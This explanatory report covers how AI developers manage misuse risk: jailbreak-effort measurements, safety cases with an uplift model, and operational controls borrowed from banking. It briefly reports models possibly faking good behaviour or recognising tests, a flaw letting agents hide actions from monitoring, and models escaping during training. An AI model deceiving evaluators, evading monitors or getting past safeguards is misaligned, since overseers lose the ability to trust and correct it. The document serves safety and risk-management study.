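The life-cycle framework encourages developers to "shift left", or address safety earlier in development, for example when choosing the training data. For the threat framework, Ee and colleagues suggest two catalogues, one of attacks on AI models and one of attacks that use AI models against other targets. They advise the catalogues' owners to consider restricting access, since attackers could learn from the contents.

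As a demonstration, the frameworks were applied to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. Gaps in the commitments included reviews before release that depend on the results of a risk assessment, and monitoring and incident response after release.

Developers and governments have since filled some of these gaps. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute published work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Vulnerability disclosure is the established practice of reporting software flaws to whoever can fix them. In June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government early access to test its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and said it would watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

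Anthropic also proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a shared framework for judging severity. Ee and colleagues had named the Forum as a suitable body for several of their recommendations.

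These steps deal mostly with jailbreaks after a model is in use. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks use MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics in roughly the way Ee and colleagues had in mind. None of this shows that developers adopted the frameworks themselves. A company can score jailbreaks carefully and still have nobody in charge of the payment data.

### Strategies that need no probabilities

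Calculating how likely layers of safeguards are to fail together requires failure rates that developers rarely know. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) consider conventional probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models. They instead recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields.

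The catalogue has five groups of strategies. One builds robustness into the design, another detects trouble early and contains it, and a third consists of systematic procedures such as checklists and scenario analysis. The other two cover opponents who adapt, and decisions spread over months or years, such as releasing a series of prototypes under controlled conditions.

Several of the strategies reduce shared failures without anyone having to estimate them. Gutfraind and Bier suggest checking a model's inputs and outputs with several kinds of filter, for much the same reason that nuclear plants use different kinds of pump. They also suggest that the system enter a safe state when something unusual happens, such as by handing over to a person. Randomisation would help the fictional company. Its abuse team examines an account after five alerts in a week, so a fraudster who stays below five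 avoids review. If the team also checked a random sample of accounts, he could never be sure of avoiding it.

Another of these strategies is a safety margin. Engineers build a lift to carry more than its stated load, and Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak gives an attacker access only to material within that margin. This inconveniences honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an adjustment two months after launch cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in testing. Many of the affected questions were about everyday health or education.

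Varied filters are less likely to miss the same attack, but they also wrongly block more honest requests in total because their mistakes overlap less. If three filters each wrongly block 1 per cent of honest requests, together they block 1 per cent if they all block the same ones, and almost 3 per cent if their mistakes are independent.

There is little evidence so far that the catalogue helps. Gutfraind and Bier cite a study of one project, a system that answered questions from a knowledge base and sometimes made things up. In that study, 15 per cent of the strategies were rated highly promising and new to the project, and another 31 per cent were already in use or had been considered. Gutfraind, who had published the catalogue, co-wrote the study. It counted promising ideas and did not consider deliberate attacks.

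The larger difficulty is knowing when to stop adding safeguards. A developer can tell without figures that two different filters are better than two similar ones, but not whether two are enough or whether the money would be better spent on the abuse team. Gutfraind and Bier accept that using probabilities may give more cost-effective protection once there are enough data.

### How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards

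Testers usually measure a system's safeguards by how much effort it takes them to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's experts counted the hours they spent. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost in dollars, using an automated toolkit and the same attacks for four models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives the hours outside testers spent and the number of requests they made.

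| Tester | System | Effort | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A leading system | 10 minutes | Found |
| AISI | Another, released six months later | Over 7 hours | Found |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | $58 | Found |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $14,000 each (estimate) | Not found |
| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours | Not found |

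Both AISI tests concerned biological misuse, and the later one took roughly forty times as long as the earlier one. The expert in the earlier test needed only a publicly known weakness, while the team in the later test had to develop a new method. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

The rows aren't directly comparable. Trajectory Labs tested cyberattacks rather than biology, under contract to the developer. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it obtained one, but a less capable model had supplied the critical parts, and Anthropic expects such models to do about as well on their own. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It estimated that a low-effort attacker using this toolkit would probably need to spend at least $14,000. For some models, expertise increased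 the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Protection also varies widely with the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models are not reliably better protected. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes robustness mostly to the effort developers put into it.

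Hours of expert work may soon be a poor measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, how hard they are to find depends more on computing power and the number of attempts the developer allows than on expert time.

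Simpler measurements, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, can be misleading. A model may refuse a single request and still comply later in the conversation, as Anthropic pointed out in a paper described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that accounts for both problems by checking whether refusals hold under common attacks and whether the model still answers harmless questions.

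### What the extra effort is worth

The measurements support the claim that layered safeguards have made the best-defended hosted models harder to misuse, above all for biological weapons. AISI attributes this partly to additional layers, including better training and real-time monitoring, and partly to faster fixes for known weaknesses.

AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, and the jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. When one technique defeats a whole system, the layers have failed together. The layers may share a weakness, or the technique may combine a separate way past each one, and the published results don't show which. This matters when deciding what to repair, because fixing one layer would stop a technique that has to defeat each layer separately, but might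 not stop one that exploits a shared weakness.

Developers who host a model can repair its safeguards after release, which is a real advantage. Within three days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By the end of the month, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked legitimate programming work more often. Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same things. It has an interest in saying so, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim.

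An attacker can also switch to a less defended model. If the fraudster only needs help that all four of FAR.AI's models can give, a jailbreak costs him at most $58, however well the other models are defended. Safeguards on the best-defended models raise his costs only if he needs something that no weakly defended model can do. Even then the protection is temporary, since open-weight models have recently matched the cyber skills of closed ones after four to seven months. A crime syndicate or a state would have little trouble paying $14,000 even during those months.

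These figures all describe testers, who are paid to keep trying. They don't show how many would-be attackers give up after an hour, or how many the developer catches while they are still trying. The 2025 espionage campaign suggests catching them matters, because the layers meant to prevent misuse had failed but Anthropic could still see what the group was doing.

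## Arguing that misuse safeguards are sufficient

Outside testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic can't judge from that figure alone whether 74 hours is enough. Engineers in several industries answer this kind of question with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

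Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before then, operators had mainly followed detailed rules. Under the new regulations, each operator had to identify the major hazards on its own platform, explain how it controlled them, and get the regulator to accept the explanation.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues proposed a similar duty for AI in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). A regulator would set limits on certain risks, and developers would have to show that they keep the risks below those limits. Their evidence would include tests of the model and facts about the company, such as its security and emergency plans. Without this duty, a company can sell a model as long as nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

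### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the fictional company wants to sell a hosted model that could help people break into hospital networks. Its safety case might contain the following. The limit on harm is invented for this example.

| Part | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The model adds less than $5 million a year to the expected harm from hospital break-ins |
| Context | This version only, on the company's own servers, with filters and account bans switched on |
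| Sub-claims | Prohibited help costs attackers weeks of work; the company will notice if that changes; it will then act in time |
| Evidence | Results from hired testers, records of bans, practice drills |
| Stated doubts | The testers could not use stolen identities; nobody knows how many attackers there are |

The case applies only in the context it specifies, so the company needs a new argument before it publishes the weights or replaces the model with a more capable one.

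The sub-claims in this table depend on safeguards. A company with a weaker model could argue instead that the model isn't capable enough to help attackers.

### Arguing that the model lacks the ability

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model's risk is acceptable because its abilities are limited, using cyberattacks as their example. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, turns each into test tasks, and sets the test conditions. If the model fails the tasks even with good tools and many attempts, the developer concludes that it can't add an unacceptable risk.

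This argument doesn't rely on knowledge of attackers or on working safeguards, so it would largely hold for a stolen copy of the model too. But the test tasks have to resemble real attacks, and the testers have to bring out everything the model can do.

Leading developers became less able to use this argument in 2025. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and notes that Anthropic had just activated stricter safeguards for a new model. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a high risk (Coulton, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on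 hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

So developers can no longer credibly argue that the strongest models are unable to help with cyberattacks. They can still argue inability for many smaller models, and for particular kinds of harm that a leading model can't yet help with. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released, so the company has to argue that those safeguards work.

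### Measuring the effort

Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of this second argument for a hypothetical developer that hosts an assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the assistant doesn't help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm. A red team of hired testers then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The testers can reword requests, split them into parts and combine pieces of several answers. The developer grades each result from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

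The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

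The timing of safeguard repairs also needs to be adjusted for testing. The hypothetical developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a new jailbreak could get through all the requests in an afternoon, while a real novice, busy with the rest of his project, might benefit from only three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the filters whenever a tester has obtained three answers.

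Suppose a project needs 40 prohibited answers, the company closes each account after 8 of them, and replacing an account takes 6 days. The attacker needs five accounts. He already has the first, so the four replacements add 24 days.

### From delay to harm

Clymer and colleagues' "uplift model" converts such a delay into an estimate of harm. It treats the chance of success as depending on how long someone works:

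risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the probability of success for someone who invests time *t*. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, then the risk if it had released no assistant, and subtracts. (The paper's formula for the second case contains the *p*(*t*) of the unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

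Safeguards stretch the time a project takes. If someone makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and getting past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) days. So:

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them

An attacker who makes one request a day needs 40 days to get the 40 answers from the unprotected model. The bans add 24 days, so he needs 64 days to reach the same chance of success he would otherwise have had after 40.

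For a simple version with invented numbers, suppose 100 people start the project each year, and every 30 days half of those still working give up. Of those who finish, 5 per cent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. Without the company's model, the project takes 100 days.

| Situation | Days needed | People who finish | Yearly harm | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model not released | 100 | 10 | $5.0 million | None |
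| Model without safeguards | 40 | 40 | $19.8 million | $14.9 million |
| Model with bans | 64 | 23 | $11.4 million | $6.4 million |

The bans cut the added harm by more than half, to $6.4 million, but that is still above the $5 million in the company's top claim. If the company closed accounts after every 6 answers, the attacker would have to replace the account six times, which would take 36 days, and the added harm would fall to $3.7 million. The company would probably also close the accounts of a larger number of honest customers.

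Tests can measure how many answers people get before a ban and how long they take to replace a banned account. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers will keep trying. The last estimate matters a good deal, because if half the remaining attackers gave up every 90 days instead of every 30, the 24-day delay would reduce yearly harm by 17 per cent instead of 43.

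The calculation also assumes that the attacker replaces his accounts one at a time and makes no progress while he waits. Someone who orders four spare accounts on the first day has them all by the sixth, before he loses his first account on the eighth, so he faces no delay. If every attacker did this, the added harm would return to $14.9 million. To keep the 24-day delay, the company has to stop one person from holding several accounts, which it failed to do with the fraudster and his twelve helpers.

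Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model, including that the number of attempts is fixed and that novices make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model. They accept that some of these are false, but argue that the developer can choose values that overstate the risk. This is reasonable for a quantity such as the number of attempts, but it doesn't help with a shortcut that the experts haven't thought of.

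### Watching the estimate after release

Safeguards can weaken after release, because far more people are looking for ways around them and some share what they find. In the example case, the red team therefore keeps working while the assistant is in use. Its members search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would, and the developer can also pay outsiders who report them. New results go into the uplift model to update the risk estimate.

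The developer commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access to the assistant within one month if the model forecasts that risk will exceed the limit. Anthropic roughly kept to such a schedule when it repaired Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices starting projects at random times, then a universal jailbreak suddenly defeating every safeguard. Each novice keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, which left two months to spare.

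The margin depends on the simulation's settings. In the company's example, an attacker who already has 35 of his 40 answers needs only five more days after a jailbreak appears. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse, which is optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known.

A month is too long for quick crimes, since the fraudster had sent all ten thousand letters by the ninth day. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and leave such cases to future work. Each of the fraudster's requests also looked like ordinary business, which makes red-teaming difficult. A red team can measure how hard it is to get a prohibited answer only if someone can tell which answers to prohibit.

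### The claims and what supports them

Clymer and colleagues arrange their conclusions as a tree of numbered claims. These are the main ones in plainer words.

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The assistant can raise risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | Its written policies |
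| The tests do not understate the risk, now or a month ahead | The red team's skill and incentives, the separate test of bans, experts' judgement |
| The forecast risk is below the limit | The uplift model |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

The top row is an inability argument that covers everyone except novices and every route except one, so a model that also helped skilled criminals would need a further case. This seriously limits the argument in cybersecurity, where AISI's tests suggest that the strongest models can carry out whole attacks.

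The bottom row is based on the assumption that no state or insider steals the model's weights. To address this, a developer could add a branch about its security to the tree, with separate evidence.

### Hired testers and real attackers

The example case requires testers who are more competent on average than individual novices, have at least the same resources, and want to succeed. The developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk. It drops contractors who do much worse than the others. Contractors may not own shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer a result that allows the release.

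These are sensible rules, and they probably make a typical tester stronger than a typical novice. But a hosted model may have millions of users, and one of them may find a jailbreak that a few dozen contractors missed. Novices can then use it without any skill. The continuing search for published jailbreaks helps, although it can't find those that people share privately.

A red team would also overstate the protection if its budget were much smaller than a novice attacker's. FAR.AI's minimum estimate for the cost of a universal jailbreak of the best-defended models is $14,000, less than half the budget Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice.

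The evidence also goes out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues judged that language models could not reliably fake good behaviour throughout safety testing. By September 2026, OpenAI was recommending that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer making the same case now would need new evidence that a model behaves the same way in testing as it will with customers.

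### People who leave for an open-weight model

The uplift model leaves out attackers who switch from the hosted assistant to another model. Suppose an attacker could finish the company's 40-answer project in 55 days with an open-weight model. The project takes 64 days on the hosted model with bans in place, so a well-informed attacker would switch. About 28 people a year would then finish the project, and the yearly harm would be $14.0 million instead of the $11.4 million in the table.

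How this affects the safety case depends on the baseline. If the experts assume the open-weight model would be available without the company's assistant, the assistant adds no harm, because every attacker prefers the open-weight model. The company's top claim is then true, but the hospitals still face $14.0 million of harm a year. If every developer takes the other models as given, each can argue that its own release adds little harm, even as the total harm grows.

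An attacker can also combine models, asking the hosted one for whatever its filters allow and an open-weight one for the rest. Clymer and colleagues let red-team members use other AI models, so their tests could reveal some of these attacks. A developer would have to make sure that the testers try combining models, and repeat the tests whenever a better open-weight model is released.

Clymer and colleagues mention that the developer of an open-weight model could instead argue that the model reduces harm overall by making society more robust. Their formula can account for this. If better backups at hospitals halved the damage from each successful attack, every harm figure in the table would halve, whichever model the attacker used. The developer would still have to show that releasing its model led to the better backups.

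### A safety case and a model of all scenarios

Touzet and colleagues consider safety cases useful but insufficient without a risk model that traces every important path from hazard to harm. People writing a safety case start from the conclusion they want to support and collect evidence for it, so they can argue well about one path and overlook another. In the example case, the conclusion depends on the experts having correctly ruled out all other paths.

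A defender can reply that risk models and safety cases have different purposes. A risk model estimates what could happen and how often, and a government could use one to decide which threats deserve attention. A safety case supports a decision about one system, and its authors must explain why the numbers are trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues' safety case also contains a small risk model.

The reply is fair, but most of the objection still holds. Without a risk model, a company can't know whether its safety case addresses the right route, and if it has only a risk model, it may never have checked whether its safeguards work as it assumed.

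### Who checks the argument

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the key dangers.

An AI developer faces a similar temptation and has a commercial reason to give in to it. In the example case, "expert assessment" supports many of the claims, and the developer chooses the experts. Independent reviewers could repeat some of the tests, question the estimates and look for missing routes if the developer gave them enough access.

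In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed making "structured safety documentation" a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

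*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed checks. After the training team writes its case, another staff member looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond, and senior leaders then review the case. Each leader can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the arguments. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

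A dissenting report directly addresses the Nimrod problem, although a colleague who wants the model to succeed may dissent only mildly. Another limitation is that the guidelines are meant only to stop models from misbehaving or escaping during training. The Indian Express notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment, so a company could follow all of them and still have no argument that its customers can't misuse the finished model.

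By its own account, OpenAI has since gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. It does not appear to have published any of the cases, so outsiders can't tell whether one exists for misuse, what limit it sets, or which doubts its authors recorded.

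Some outsiders have partial access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people there for four months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations will examine how models behave and whether monitoring would catch a model that works against its developers. None of the four has the job of testing how well safeguards stop criminals.

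OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

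An earlier review shows why this access is useful. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models by then.

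## Managing the risk day to day

The evidence in a safety case describes a company's safeguards when they were tested, but gaps can open or go unnoticed in daily use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. Anthropic has filtered requests for help with biological weapons since May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August.

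Operational risk managers routinely look for gaps like this. They record what has gone wrong, watch a few indicators, rehearse emergencies, control changes, and have some people check others' work. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, recording and reporting out of their review of open problems to keep it manageable. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers all three, using a framework adapted from older industries.

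### Records of losses and near misses

A bank records each operational loss above a set amount, with its date, cause and cost. Many companies also record near misses, events that could have done harm but didn't. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. The fictional company's record might include these entries.

| Event | Harm | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
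| A fraudster used twelve accounts to write ten thousand letters | Pensioners lost savings | Card details never reached the abuse team |
| Another fraudster lost his account before he sent anything | None | A random check of accounts |
| An engineer who had left could still copy the weights for three days | None | Luck |

The last entry is probably the most useful, because no barrier worked.

Banks mainly record their own losses. An AI company also has to record harm to other people, which it will usually learn about only if banks, police or victims report it.

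Managing risk day to day depends on staff reporting their own mistakes. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level can filter out bad news because they have incentives to perform well and pass on good news, so senior managers see only a small part of what they need to know. They recommend anonymous reporting and what aviation calls a "just culture", in which people can report problems without retaliation.

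Most banks have few large losses, so banks also pool their data. AI has the beginnings of a shared record in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One entry covers breaches by Anthropic's models (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)). A public record like this can include only what someone has made public, which rules out most near misses.

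### How banks modelled their losses

Banks used their records to model a year's losses as the sum of a random number of random amounts:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here *N* is the number of losses in the year and each *X* is the size of one loss. Analysts estimate from past data how often losses occur and how their sizes vary. A computer then simulates many thousands of years and adds up the losses in each.

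Suppose the fictional company has to compensate victims of misuse. It expects four incidents a year on average, and each costs either $100,000 or, rarely, $50 million. The table shows how the result depends on the share of incidents that cost $50 million. All the inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes incidents are independent.

| Share of large incidents | Average yearly loss | Loss exceeded in about one year in 1,000 |
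|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.4 million | $51 million |
| 2% | $4.4 million | $100 million |

The last column matters because international rules from 2004 let banks use their own models, with their supervisors' approval, to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses. The capital had to cover all but the worst year in a thousand. In the example, the required amount doubles if 2 per cent of incidents are large instead of 1 per cent.

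The company could hardly tell from its own records whether the true share of large incidents is 1 per cent or 2 per cent. It would see about 40 incidents in ten years, and the chance that none of them is large is 67 per cent at the lower share and 45 per cent at the higher. Two competent analysts could look at the same ten years without a large incident and recommend very different amounts.

Banks had more data than this, but their results also depended heavily on a few very large losses. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace banks' own models with a standard formula. The committee objected that the models were complex and that banks' methods varied too much to compare their results. The formula uses the size of a bank's business and, where national regulators choose, its past losses. Banks can still use loss models for their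 own planning.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require AI developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with limits set in advance. But if each developer chose its own method, a regulator might learn more about the choice of method than about the risk. The banks' model should work well for frequent, small losses, and the company could use it to decide how many people the abuse team needs.

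### What a clean record is worth

Now suppose the company has gone three years without a serious misuse incident. If such incidents happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of three clean years is e^(−3λ). This chance falls to 5 per cent when

λ = ln 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 1

A company that has gone three years without an incident can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one incident a year. It would need about 30 years without an incident to rule out rates above one in ten years. Ten companies with three incident-free years each could reach 30 years by pooling their records, but only if they all faced much the same risk.

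If the company notices only half of all incidents, the upper limit on the true rate doubles to two a year. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but a developer may replace its model several times in three years, and an old model's clean record is weak evidence of a more capable successor's incident rate.

Near misses can narrow the estimate. Suppose the company recorded 30 in three years and its staff judge that one in twenty would have become a serious incident with slightly worse luck. That suggests an underlying rate of about 0.5 a year. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, but colleagues can debate it case by case, something they couldn't do if they had no incidents or near misses to examine.

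### An indicator, a limit and a response

Serious incidents are too rare to guide decisions, so managers watch indicators that change sooner. Campos and colleagues pair each key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, with a key control indicator, which measures how well safeguards are working. When the risk indicator reaches its limit, the control indicator has to meet a target.

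Campos and colleagues give an example using Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI also used to estimate harm. If a model solves 60 per cent of the puzzles, the developer must protect the weights to RAND's security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. If the developer can't meet the target, it must pause development until it can. The numbers are fictional, and Campos and colleagues accept that nobody can yet establish such links rigorously.

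One indicator they suggest for safeguards against misuse is the number of jailbroken interactions per month. The fictional company could estimate this by drawing 100,000 conversations at random each month. Software screens them, and staff then count the ones in which the model gave prohibited help with breaking into networks. The limits below are invented.

| Confirmed cases in the sample | Required response |
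|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The abuse team repairs the filter for each technique it finds |
| 5 to 9 | The abuse team tells the manager who owns the risk the same day, repairs the filter within a week and samples weekly |
| 10 or more | Within 24 hours, the manager restricts help with network security to verified customers. The next model's release waits until the count is below 5 |

The monthly count varies by chance, so with a limit of 10 and a true average of 5, the company will restrict its customers unnecessarily in about 3 per cent of months. If the average doubles to 10, the count will stay below the limit in 46 per cent of months. The company should therefore set the limit well below the average it can't accept. If that average is 15, a limit of 10 will catch it in 93 per cent of months.

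A low count may also mean that the screening software has stopped recognising jailbreaks. To check this, the company can plant known examples in the sample and see how many the software finds. The sample will also lack any conversations that the company has promised customers not to store. A count of banned accounts is easier to collect but harder to interpret, since it rises both when misuse grows and when the abuse team improves.

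The company has to agree on how it will respond to different monthly case counts before it sees them. In the week of a product launch, almost everyone will have a reason to think that a count of twelve is a fluke.

Campos and colleagues would put all this in the risk register. The entry for network break-ins would list the manager who owns the risk, the level of risk before and after safeguards, both kinds of indicator with their limits, and a plan with dates and resources. They want most of this work finished before the final training run, because security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release approaches. Monitoring continues after release and should also cover outside changes, such as criminals' growing use of AI or better tools for running models.

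### Who takes the risk, who checks and who audits

A product manager whose launch depends on the number of jailbreaks should probably not be the person who counts them. Banks deal with this kind of conflict by dividing risk work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who would belong to each group in an AI company. The last column applies his scheme to the fictional company.

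| Line | Job | People in an AI company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build the product and manage its risks | Research leads, product managers and the executives above them | A product manager decides how many accounts one payment card can open |
| Second | Advise and challenge the first line | Risk, legal and compliance staff | A risk analyst counts the jailbreaks in the monthly sample |
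| Third | Check both, and report to the board | Internal auditors | An auditor opens fake fraud accounts and times the response |

The chief risk officer belongs to the second line. Campos and colleagues want this person to be accountable for how the company manages risk without owning any of the risks, because someone who decides whether to take a risk is badly placed to challenge the decision. Auditors report to the board because its outside members work part-time and would otherwise depend on executives for information about the executives' own work.

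The scheme became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75 per cent of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. When Schuett wrote in 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the AI research laboratories appeared to have adopted it, although the big companies had internal auditors.

Critics of the three lines of defense model point out that first-line staff earn more by taking risks, and that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge them and may see only what the first line chooses to show. The model can also create a false sense of security, since each group may assume that another has dealt with a problem. Its wide adoption did not prevent later scandals, though companies may have applied it badly.

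Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk. There is a little evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. These are perceptions, though, and managers may feel safer simply because an auditor has visited.

His best argument is that some practices seem good when described but do not work, and that nobody will find them without trying. Anthropic's contractor filters are a fair example. A reviewer who read the company's policy would have learned that it had filters, but an auditor who sent a prohibited test request through every route into the model would probably have found the route that lacked them.

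### Changes, rehearsals and the power to stop

Many gaps in safeguards begin with a sensible change. Suppose an engineer starts deleting the company's logs sooner to save storage. Two weeks later, a manager moves the abuse team's review from weekly to monthly. Neither change does much harm alone, but together they mean that the logs are gone by the time anyone looks for them. Under change control, nobody alters an important system until a second person has reviewed the effects and there is a way to reverse the change. An AI company would apply this to new models, filters, tools and groups of users, and would repeat the tests on which its safety case relies.

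Rehearsals test how staff respond. The company might simulate a call from a hospital at three on a Saturday morning, with evidence that an attacker is using the company's model. The exercise would show who answers and whether that person can suspend the account or switch off a feature for every customer. In the letter fraud, a bank's warning was left with customer support for five days, a problem that an hour's exercise would have exposed.

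During an attack on Hugging Face, staff first tried to analyse the intruder's actions with hosted AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

Some industries let any worker stop a production line or a dangerous job. An AI company needs to give the person on duty the same power and assure her that nobody will punish her for a false alarm. Suppose that pausing a service for a day costs $200,000 and that failing to stop an attack would cost its victims $50 million. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 0.4 per cent. An employee left to her own judgement may well wait for much stronger evidence, because her company pays for the pause while strangers bear the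 losses from an attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

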